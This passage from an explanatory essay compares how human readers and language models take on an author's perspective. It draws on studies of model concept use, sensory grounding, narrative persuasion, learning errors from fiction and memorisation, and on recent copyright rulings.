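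But consistency didn't make the models right. DeepSeek-R1 failed at using concepts about as often as the others. In another automated test, models answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded their own answers. On that test, o3-mini did slightly worse than average.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have found computer-checked proofs, which is hard to explain if models can only recite definitions, because the checker rejects any step that misapplies a definition. But a finished proof doesn't show how many bad steps the model discarded.

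The mix of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe could explain both results. The process that recalls a definition may be separate from the one that finds a rhyme, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to check the rhyme against the definition. So a model may correctly explain how the columnist judges statistics and still fail to judge a new statistic as she would.

### What text leaves out

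Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if humanlike understanding depends on having a body, most models can't understand language as people do, because they learn from text alone. Text can leave out bodily experience, just as an inflation index records the price of bread but not the smell of a bakery or the ache of carrying shopping home.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models learn about such things. The study used two large surveys in which people had rated words. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or through the actions of five parts of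 the body. For "flower", the questions included how much people experience it by smelling and by moving the torso.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words in the same way. They checked whether each model's ratings matched individual people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of a weaker match.

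| Qualities rated | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or action, such as pleasantness | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory, such as smell and touch | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands or torso | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The models therefore learned much more about how people feel about things than about how people sense and handle them. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because writers seldom describe movements, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. A person who writes about buying potatoes will probably mention the price but not how their shoulders moved.

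The ratings measure what a model knows about experience and don't measure whether it has any experience itself. The original question asked how much "you" experience something, and the model kept answering that it had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much human beings experience it instead. GPT-4's good scores therefore mean that it can predict what people report.

### Images and people born blind

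GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The two models trained on images agreed better with people, especially on qualities that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Some of the benefit extended to touch, presumably because a picture of a brick shows a lot about how it would feel.

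But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate their effects. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images can't be the only way to reach that level. The bridge feature is more direct evidence that models connect words with pictures, since it responded to both, but that connection doesn't cover smell, touch or movement.

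People born blind can learn a lot about colour. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which they represented colours and responded to them much as sighted people do. Brain scans suggest that people born blind represent the colours of objects in the dorsal anterior temporal lobe, a region important for language and abstract knowledge, but not in the visual cortex. Sighted people have the same kind of representation in that region. Language can apparently teach someone who has never seen colours how they relate to one another and to objects.

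This is a good reply to the claim that a word like "red" is meaningless to people who haven't seen red, but it is weaker support for the claim that a model needs no senses at all. A blind child can feel and taste a strawberry while hearing someone call it red. Xu and colleagues point out that the senses overlap, so touch and inner sensation can supply some of what sight would have. The child also needs far less language than GPT-3, whose training text would, by one estimate, take a person 20,000 years to read.

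Blind people's knowledge of colour also has a limit. A blind physicist may know more about red light than most sighted people and still not know what red looks like. Nagel made the same point about bats, arguing that a person could know every fact about echolocation without knowing what it is like to use it.

### What comes to mind

Ratings show what a model knows when asked the right question, but a perspective also depends on what a person thinks of without being asked about it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested this with 293 abstract words, such as "justice", from an earlier study with people. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for the properties or situations that each word brought to mind, and sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social situations, and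 associations with other words.

The models gave far more word associations than people did and far fewer feelings and inner states. They also used these categories for different words than people did. The best model's pattern across words correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37 on average, whereas two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment with other words and categories gave similar figures, 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

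The size of the gap is misleading because the human figures compare group averages. One person's answers to each word would also fall well short of 0.97. But averaging can't explain why the models agreed with each other, or why they all mentioned feelings so rarely.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, colour, morality and other qualities, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. In two smaller models, the researchers also found internal features that corresponded to these qualities. Strengthening a feature for inner states made one model mention them 9.4 percentage points more often. The models had the information but, when answering freely, didn't use it as people do. This gap, found in models from 2026, resembles the one between defining concepts and using them in the Potemkin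 study.

If the same tendency affects whole essays, a model asked about a rent increase may write about affordability, landlords and policy, and leave out the tenant's worry on opening the letter. The essay would then differ from the tenant's perspective in what is prominent, in Camp's sense. A user could correct this by asking how the tenant feels, but then the user has supplied the missing part of the perspective.

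### Her subject, her reasons and her experience

The evidence that models understand is strongest when the question is about the columnist's subject. She complains that the inflation index neglects what poor households buy. Suppose that food prices rise by 10% and all other prices by 2%. If the index gives food a weight of 15%, it rises by 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2, or 3.2%. A family that spends 40% of its money on food faces an increase of 5.2%. To understand her complaint, a model has to connect the weights, the prices and the family's budget, and work out what would happen if any of them changed. This doesn't require having been hungry, and text contains plenty of material on how indexes work, from which models can form the concepts and general methods they need. To test whether a particular model reasons this way or just repeats a familiar criticism, a researcher can give it new numbers and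 an unfamiliar index.

Understanding why she holds her view is harder. Some of her reasons are in the essays, and a model can connect them in the same way. It should then be able to predict what would change her mind, including whether she would trust the index if a university with nothing to gain published it. The evidence that models can do this for a real author is indirect. Andreas's small network tracked which type of author was writing, and experts often mistook the Dennett model's answers for his own, but neither experiment tested whether a model could identify why an author believed something.

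The cause of her suspicion may also be missing from the text. Perhaps she grew up around her mother's market stall and remembers a surveyor who walked past every month without asking the price of anything. If she never wrote about this, a model can't learn it from her essays. It could infer from other people's accounts of similar childhoods that something like this happened, but it would be guessing about a type of person. And if it favours word associations, as the models in *The Grounding Gap* did, it may attribute her distrust entirely to arguments about method and miss that she is still angry.

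If she does write about the stall, the model could learn that she felt overlooked, predict which details would upset her, and describe the feeling well enough to move a reader. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the emotional associations of words are among the things models learn best. But the experiments measure what a model can report or predict, not whether it knows what it was like to stand behind that stall and watch the surveyor walk past. A blind physicist can likewise report correctly about red without knowing what it is like to see it. A model that has no experiences lacks this kind of knowledge, however good its description is. Even if a model does have experiences, there is no reason to think that processing her sentence about the surveyor feels anything like being the child who saw him.

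## How people take on a perspective by reading, and how models differ

Like a model, the columnist's human readers were never at her mother's market stall. They have paid rent, and some have felt overlooked, but they learn her outlook from the same 300 essays a researcher would use to fine-tune a model. Some readers come to distrust official figures as she does. If reading can pass on a perspective to a person, training might do something similar to a model, depending on how reading works and how much it changes people.

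### Thinking another person's thoughts

In his 1969 essay *Phenomenology of Reading*, the literary critic Georges Poulet argues that when someone reads a book, the author's ideas become ideas in the reader's mind. Poulet reports that he thinks these ideas as his "very own" rather than as the author's. He reasons that every thought needs a thinker, so while he reads, a second "I" that isn't his is thinking in him. His own consciousness remains alongside it and observes.

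Poulet thinks that reading blurs the difference between attributing a claim and endorsing it. But his evidence is the introspection of one professional reader, and the state he describes ends when he closes the book. By Camp's test of range, this is a borrowed perspective. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of it stays with the reader.

Readers also refuse to accept some of what a story states. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a story which states that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers accept that Giselda killed her baby, just as they would accept a dragon, but they don't accept that she was right to do it. They conclude instead that the narrator has terrible values. Philosophers call this refusal imaginative resistance.

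Tamar Gendler argued in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000) that readers could imagine such a world but don't want to. They suspect that the author is recommending a way of looking at the real world, and they don't want to adopt it. Other philosophers think readers can't imagine it. In Stephen Yablo's example, children hunting for an oval pick up a five-fingered maple leaf, and the narrator declares that they have found one. Readers have no moral objection to oval leaves, but they still can't accept the sentence as true in the story. Each explanation may be right about different cases. Gendler's fits a historian who can explain in detail why a society killed infant girls but refuses to share its view for the length of a story.

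Readers seem to resist an outlook more when the author states it openly. Camp's reader of *Gone with the Wind* would probably balk at a sentence saying that slavery was right, but hopes that Scarlett will save her plantation because the novel makes her troubles prominent. Similarly, the columnist's readers might reject the claim that statisticians are liars but still pick up, over 300 essays, her habit of looking first at who published a figure.

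### Absorption and belief

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) tested whether people who are more absorbed in a story end up with beliefs closer to those it implies. Students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a mall. The story implies, without arguing, that malls are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need closer supervision and that the world is unjust. The students then answered questions about these subjects and rated their absorption using 15 statements, including one about how easily they could picture the events.

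In three experiments with 97, 69 and 274 students, the half who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common than the other half did. The differences were about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the difference in the smallest experiment could have been due to chance. In the largest experiment, the more absorbed students also thought the world was less just. This finding is the closest to a perspective, because believing that the world is unjust can influence how someone explains events unrelated to malls.

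Green and Brock tested whether people who already think the world is dangerous find such a story more absorbing. They measured the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks before the students read it, and those beliefs didn't predict absorption. The more absorbed students also changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and justice. In a fourth experiment, with 258 participants, instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the story.

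Being absorbed in a story may change readers' views by making them less critical. When Green and Brock asked students to circle anything in a story that seemed false, the more absorbed half circled about 4 things on average, and the other half circled between 10 and 11.

To find out how much a story changes people overall, researchers have to compare its readers with people who didn't read it. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined many such studies. Exposure to a story correlated with beliefs that agreed with it at 0.17, across 7,376 people, and with attitudes at 0.19. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation r corresponds to a gap between their averages, in standard deviations, of

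d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the story more than a randomly chosen non-reader does, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the newest large analysis, gives similar figures for film, television and radio. It combined 77 experimental comparisons covering 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, narratives moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.21. The effects were about as large after a delay as immediately, but larger in laboratory and online studies than in the field. Dramas made purely to entertain had about the same effect as dramas designed to persuade.

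The evidence is weaker for print, which is what the columnist writes and models mostly learn from. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports a correlation of only 0.063 over 25 studies, and no significant effect for printed stories. Stories may also not be much more persuasive than plain argument. In the 14 comparisons where Rahmani and colleagues could compare a narrative with a non-narrative message that had the same content, the narrative did slightly better on average, but the difference was not significant.

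Some outlooks don't spread this way. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that conspiracist fiction did not persuade its audience. Suspicion of the authorities is close to the columnist's outlook, so her readers' distrust may come more from her evidence, or from their own dealings with ministries, than from how well she tells a shopkeeper's story.

### Beliefs that lose their source

People often remember what they read but forget how much to trust it. Green and Brock told some students that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction. The label mostly did not affect their beliefs or how absorbed they were in the story. In the largest experiment, which also presented the story to some students as a doctor's dream, about a third of participants misremembered soon afterwards whether it was true.

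In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had participants read short stories that contained both true and false statements about the world, then take a general knowledge test. Participants used both the true and the false statements to answer the questions, and reading a story more than once strengthened the effect. They knew that they were using the stories. Yet reading the stories also made them more likely to think that they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answers were errors that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

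*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that neither warning students about errors in stories nor making the stories easier to read reduced their reliance on those errors. Students relied on the errors less when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but did not stop entirely. People seem to rely on errors despite warnings because they don't keep checking a story as they read. Warnings on plausible false claims also had little effect on Slocum and colleagues' models.

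A belief picked up from reading can also grow stronger afterward. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs immediately and a larger one in a group tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty had returned to normal two weeks later.

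Psychologists call such a delayed increase a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember the message but forget the reason to discount it. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish a true sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time, from a relative one, in which a message from a credible source loses its advantage over one from a doubtful source but neither becomes more persuasive. Appel and Richter report a true sleeper effect, but their experiment was small. Rahmani and colleagues found roughly equal effects before and after a delay, which suggests that the influence of stories more often stays the same than grows.

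Forgetting the source can't fully explain why people learn errors from stories, because a person can know that a claim came from a story and still give it as the answer. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, found that only the older children in their study repeated the stories' errors in a later test, even though they were better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard things.

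### Fiction and understanding other people

Beliefs about stabbings are opinions, but reading might also improve people's ability to work out what others think and feel. That would help them simulate a perspective whether or not they came to hold it.

In 2013, the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at recognizing others' emotions. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading* reprints their paper, which describes five experiments. In the first, 86 people read a short literary or non-fiction text, then chose a word for the emotion in each of several photographs of people's eyes. The literary readers scored higher. Later experiments used this and other tests to compare literary fiction with popular fiction, and the literary readers mostly did better. Kidd and Castano attribute this to literary authors leaving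 more of their characters' inner lives for the reader to work out.

Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. Panero and colleagues (2016), in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, combined work from three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no significant advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, non-fiction or reading nothing. Kidd and Castano objected to the groups' handling of the data. *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind*, the group's reply, reports that the original pattern was still missing when Kidd and Castano reanalysed the data by their preferred method. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 well-known studies, and Science in the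 Classroom lists Kidd and Castano's among those that failed to replicate.

*The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, by van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, reports a repeat of the fifth experiment with 393 people, with results largely consistent with the original. But in their earlier analysis of the same experiment, which used different rules about whose answers to exclude, the difference between literary and popular fiction disappeared. Pooling their results with the original and the other direct replications gave a small effect that was not significant.

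The broader claim that fiction of any kind helps a little has held up better. In *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 studies and found that fiction readers scored 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations higher on social cognition than people who read non-fiction or nothing. In Kidd and Castano's first experiment, the standard deviation of literary readers' scores on the eyes test was about 4.4 pictures out of 36, so an advantage of 0.15 would be about two-thirds of a picture. In *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024) combined 70 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations. The benefit was statistically significant only for empathy and for working out other people's mental states.

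Two experiments with longer reading assignments found no advantage for fiction, though more reading should help more if it builds a lasting skill. Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, randomly assigned young adults to read fiction, read non-fiction about subjects such as natural science, or give up reading for pleasure. Both reading groups were assigned 15 hours of reading, at 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Among the 210 participants with complete results, the fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups in understanding others, empathy or their social lives. In a smaller experiment, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) had 104 people read an entire book over seven days, and the kind of book made no difference.

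People who have read a lot of fiction tend to understand others slightly better. In a 2024 analysis, Wimmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between lifetime fiction reading and cognitive skills overall, with the strongest correlation for verbal ability. But Panero and colleagues point out that people who are already good at understanding others may be drawn to novels, so the correlation doesn't show that reading novels improves this skill.

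Dodell-Feder and colleagues suggest that the small gains after a single story may be priming, in which the story puts readers in a temporary frame of mind for thinking about people. If so, a short story affects a reader somewhat as a prompt affects a model, changing the next few answers but not the underlying ability. But the changes in belief that follow reading often last for weeks. Reading seems better at giving people new beliefs than at improving their ability to understand others, whereas pretraining gives a model both the beliefs and the ability.

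### How much they read and how exactly they remember it

Someone who reads a 100,000-word book every week for 60 years will read about 312 million words, or 416 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 36,000 times as many. If this person also read all the columnist's essays, the essays would make up about 1 in 700 of the words they read in their lifetime, compared with 1 in 25 million of the model's training tokens. People also learn from parents, colleagues and rent bills, but as a share of reading, even a minor columnist can matter more to a person than almost any single author can to a model in pretraining.

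People quickly lose the wording of what they read and keep the meaning. In a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs, people heard a passage about the invention of the telescope, with a sentence saying that a man had sent a letter to Galileo. After another 80 syllables, less than half a minute later, they could hardly tell whether a test sentence had the same word order as the original. They still noticed if the test sentence said that Galileo had sent the letter. Actors and people who memorise scripture can keep the exact words, but only by practising them.

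Models memorize some texts word for word as a side effect of training. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and others tested how well open-weight models could reproduce books. The largest models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely. Copies and quotations of both are common online.

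A model could reproduce *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without sharing Orwell's suspicion of official language, and many people who share that suspicion couldn't quote a paragraph of the book. But people and models remember text differently, and this affects how they learn outlooks. People forget the wording and keep the gist, while a model is trained only to predict the wording, so it learns the gist only where that helps with prediction. It does help for most text, because no model has room to memorize everything it reads. But a model can get the words of a heavily repeated book right without grasping the outlook behind them.

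Courts have also considered the comparison with human readers, because AI companies copied millions of books for training without asking the authors. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use under American copyright law. He likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing works. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this comparison inapt, because teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce countless competing books. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. The US Copyright Office had rejected the analogy in a report that May, partly because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and histories, whereas training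 begins with perfect copies. Alsup's ruling did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and that September the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over it. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce, while the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of its training pictures. None of these decisions depended on whether a model takes on an author's outlook, which copyright doesn't protect.

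### A self that can object

An adult who reads the columnist's book already has opinions, loyalties and a rough idea of how ministries work. A reader who once worked in a statistics office may disagree with it throughout and finish with more faith in official figures than before. Pretraining begins with random weights, so at first the model has no views that could lead it to reject a text. At that stage, it is more like a small child, who also acquires a first outlook from other people before having one to judge it by.

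Knowledge from earlier training can keep a model from adopting false claims during fine-tuning. It prevented Slocum and colleagues' model from consistently adopting a false law of gravity. People's prior knowledge sometimes protects them less. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), participants answered general knowledge questions and then read stories containing errors. They later repeated the errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. They were equally likely to pick up an error whether or not they had known the correct answer.

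This doesn't show that people are more gullible than models. Repeating a wrong answer in a quiz is a much lower standard than passing the tests of belief depth. Slocum and colleagues also used tens of thousands of documents for each claim, while the human readers read a few stories.

People can also resist an outlook they understand by refusing it. Gendler's reader sees what Giselda's narrator wants and declines. An assistant can refuse in conversation too, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked it to play an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. But pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning on a text include no step at which the model can refuse, so its weights change regardless of what it would have said about the text if asked.

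Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because it can only strengthen behavior the model was already inclined to try, so the model's existing outlook has some influence on what it becomes. A person who avoids an author they find repellent has much more influence over what they become than the model does.

People can examine what they read and object to it, but much of the time they don't. In Green and Brock's study, absorbed readers circled fewer than half as many false notes as the others. Students in other research who had been warned about errors still learned them.

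### Whether human learning is diffuse too

Few of the columnist's readers could say which essay or writer first made them wary of official figures. This doesn't show that human learning is as diffuse as a model's, with each opinion coming from a vast number of texts that each contributed almost nothing.

The experiments on memory don't support this, because people can forget where a belief came from even when it came from a single text. Marsh and colleagues' participants could think they had always known a false fact that they had read in one story shortly before.

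Researchers can test a text's effect on people by giving it to a random half of a group, just as they can test a document's effect on a model by retraining the model without it. In the experiments on people, a single story typically shifts beliefs on its subject by about a third of a standard deviation, whereas removing one ordinary document from a model's pretraining data usually changes almost nothing.

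That comparison unfairly favours the human author. In an experiment, an adult reads one text and answers questions about its subject soon afterwards, which is closer to fine-tuning a model, or to pasting the text into a conversation, than to pretraining. Nobody can rerun a person's life without one book to see what difference it made. A man who has read the columnist for 20 years, along with two other newspapers, might distrust the inflation index just as much if she had never written, because other writers and his own shopping would have led him to the same view.

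So what a person learns is partly spread across many sources, but probably much less so than what a model learns in pretraining. A person reads so little that one author can supply most of what they know about a subject. Most people who read seriously can name a book that changed their mind, though they may sometimes be mistaken. A claim like "I stopped trusting the crime figures after reading her essay on burglary" can be true of a person, but it will rarely be true of a base model unless the subject is as obscure as that of the survey of market-stall prices.

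People can also remember the reading itself. The man may recall that he read the burglary essay on a train, that it annoyed him, and that a police officer later told him part of it was wrong. If he then learns that the columnist invented her shopkeepers, he can reconsider the opinions he got from her, though he will miss those whose source he has forgotten. A model has no comparable memory of processing the essay in training. It may be able to say that she wrote about burglary, and even that her essays were probably in its training data, but it infers this from what it knows about her and about language models.

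### Choosing what to read and living with it

The columnist's readers mostly chose her, and people who find her tiresome read something else. Her audience therefore already leans her way, and each essay gives them more reason to come back. In this way, a person's outlook helps select the texts that shape it further. Rahmani and colleagues mention this as one reason stories might persuade where political messages fail, since people will sit through a good drama that contains views they would otherwise avoid.

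Developers choose a model's pretraining data, so the selection doesn't reflect the model's own preferences. The model processes a columnist's articles in the same way as the statements of a press officer who dislikes her. One advantage is that it learns outlooks a human reader would have avoided all their life. An assistant that searches the web does choose what to read, but normally only for one conversation.

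A person who takes on the columnist's outlook then has to live by it, and her perspective will come to include things she didn't get from the essays. Suppose she ignores the official flood map because she thinks the agency that drew it wants a bigger budget, and buys a house by the river. If the river floods, she has a strong reason to rethink how she judges official figures. If it doesn't, she may become more confident than the columnist ever was. She might also quarrel with a brother who works for the agency, and find that the quarrel matters more to her than being right.

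In pretraining, the only consequence of a prediction is a larger or smaller error on the next word. Post-training adds others, such as a rater marking down an answer that dismisses the flood map, or a program rejecting code that doesn't run. These consequences can change a model a great deal, but they depend on how an answer scores, and a rater who has never seen the river can give bad advice a high score. If an assistant tells a buyer to ignore the map, the buyer has to clean up after the flood. The assistant will give the next buyer the same advice unless its developers hear about the flood and train it to answer differently.
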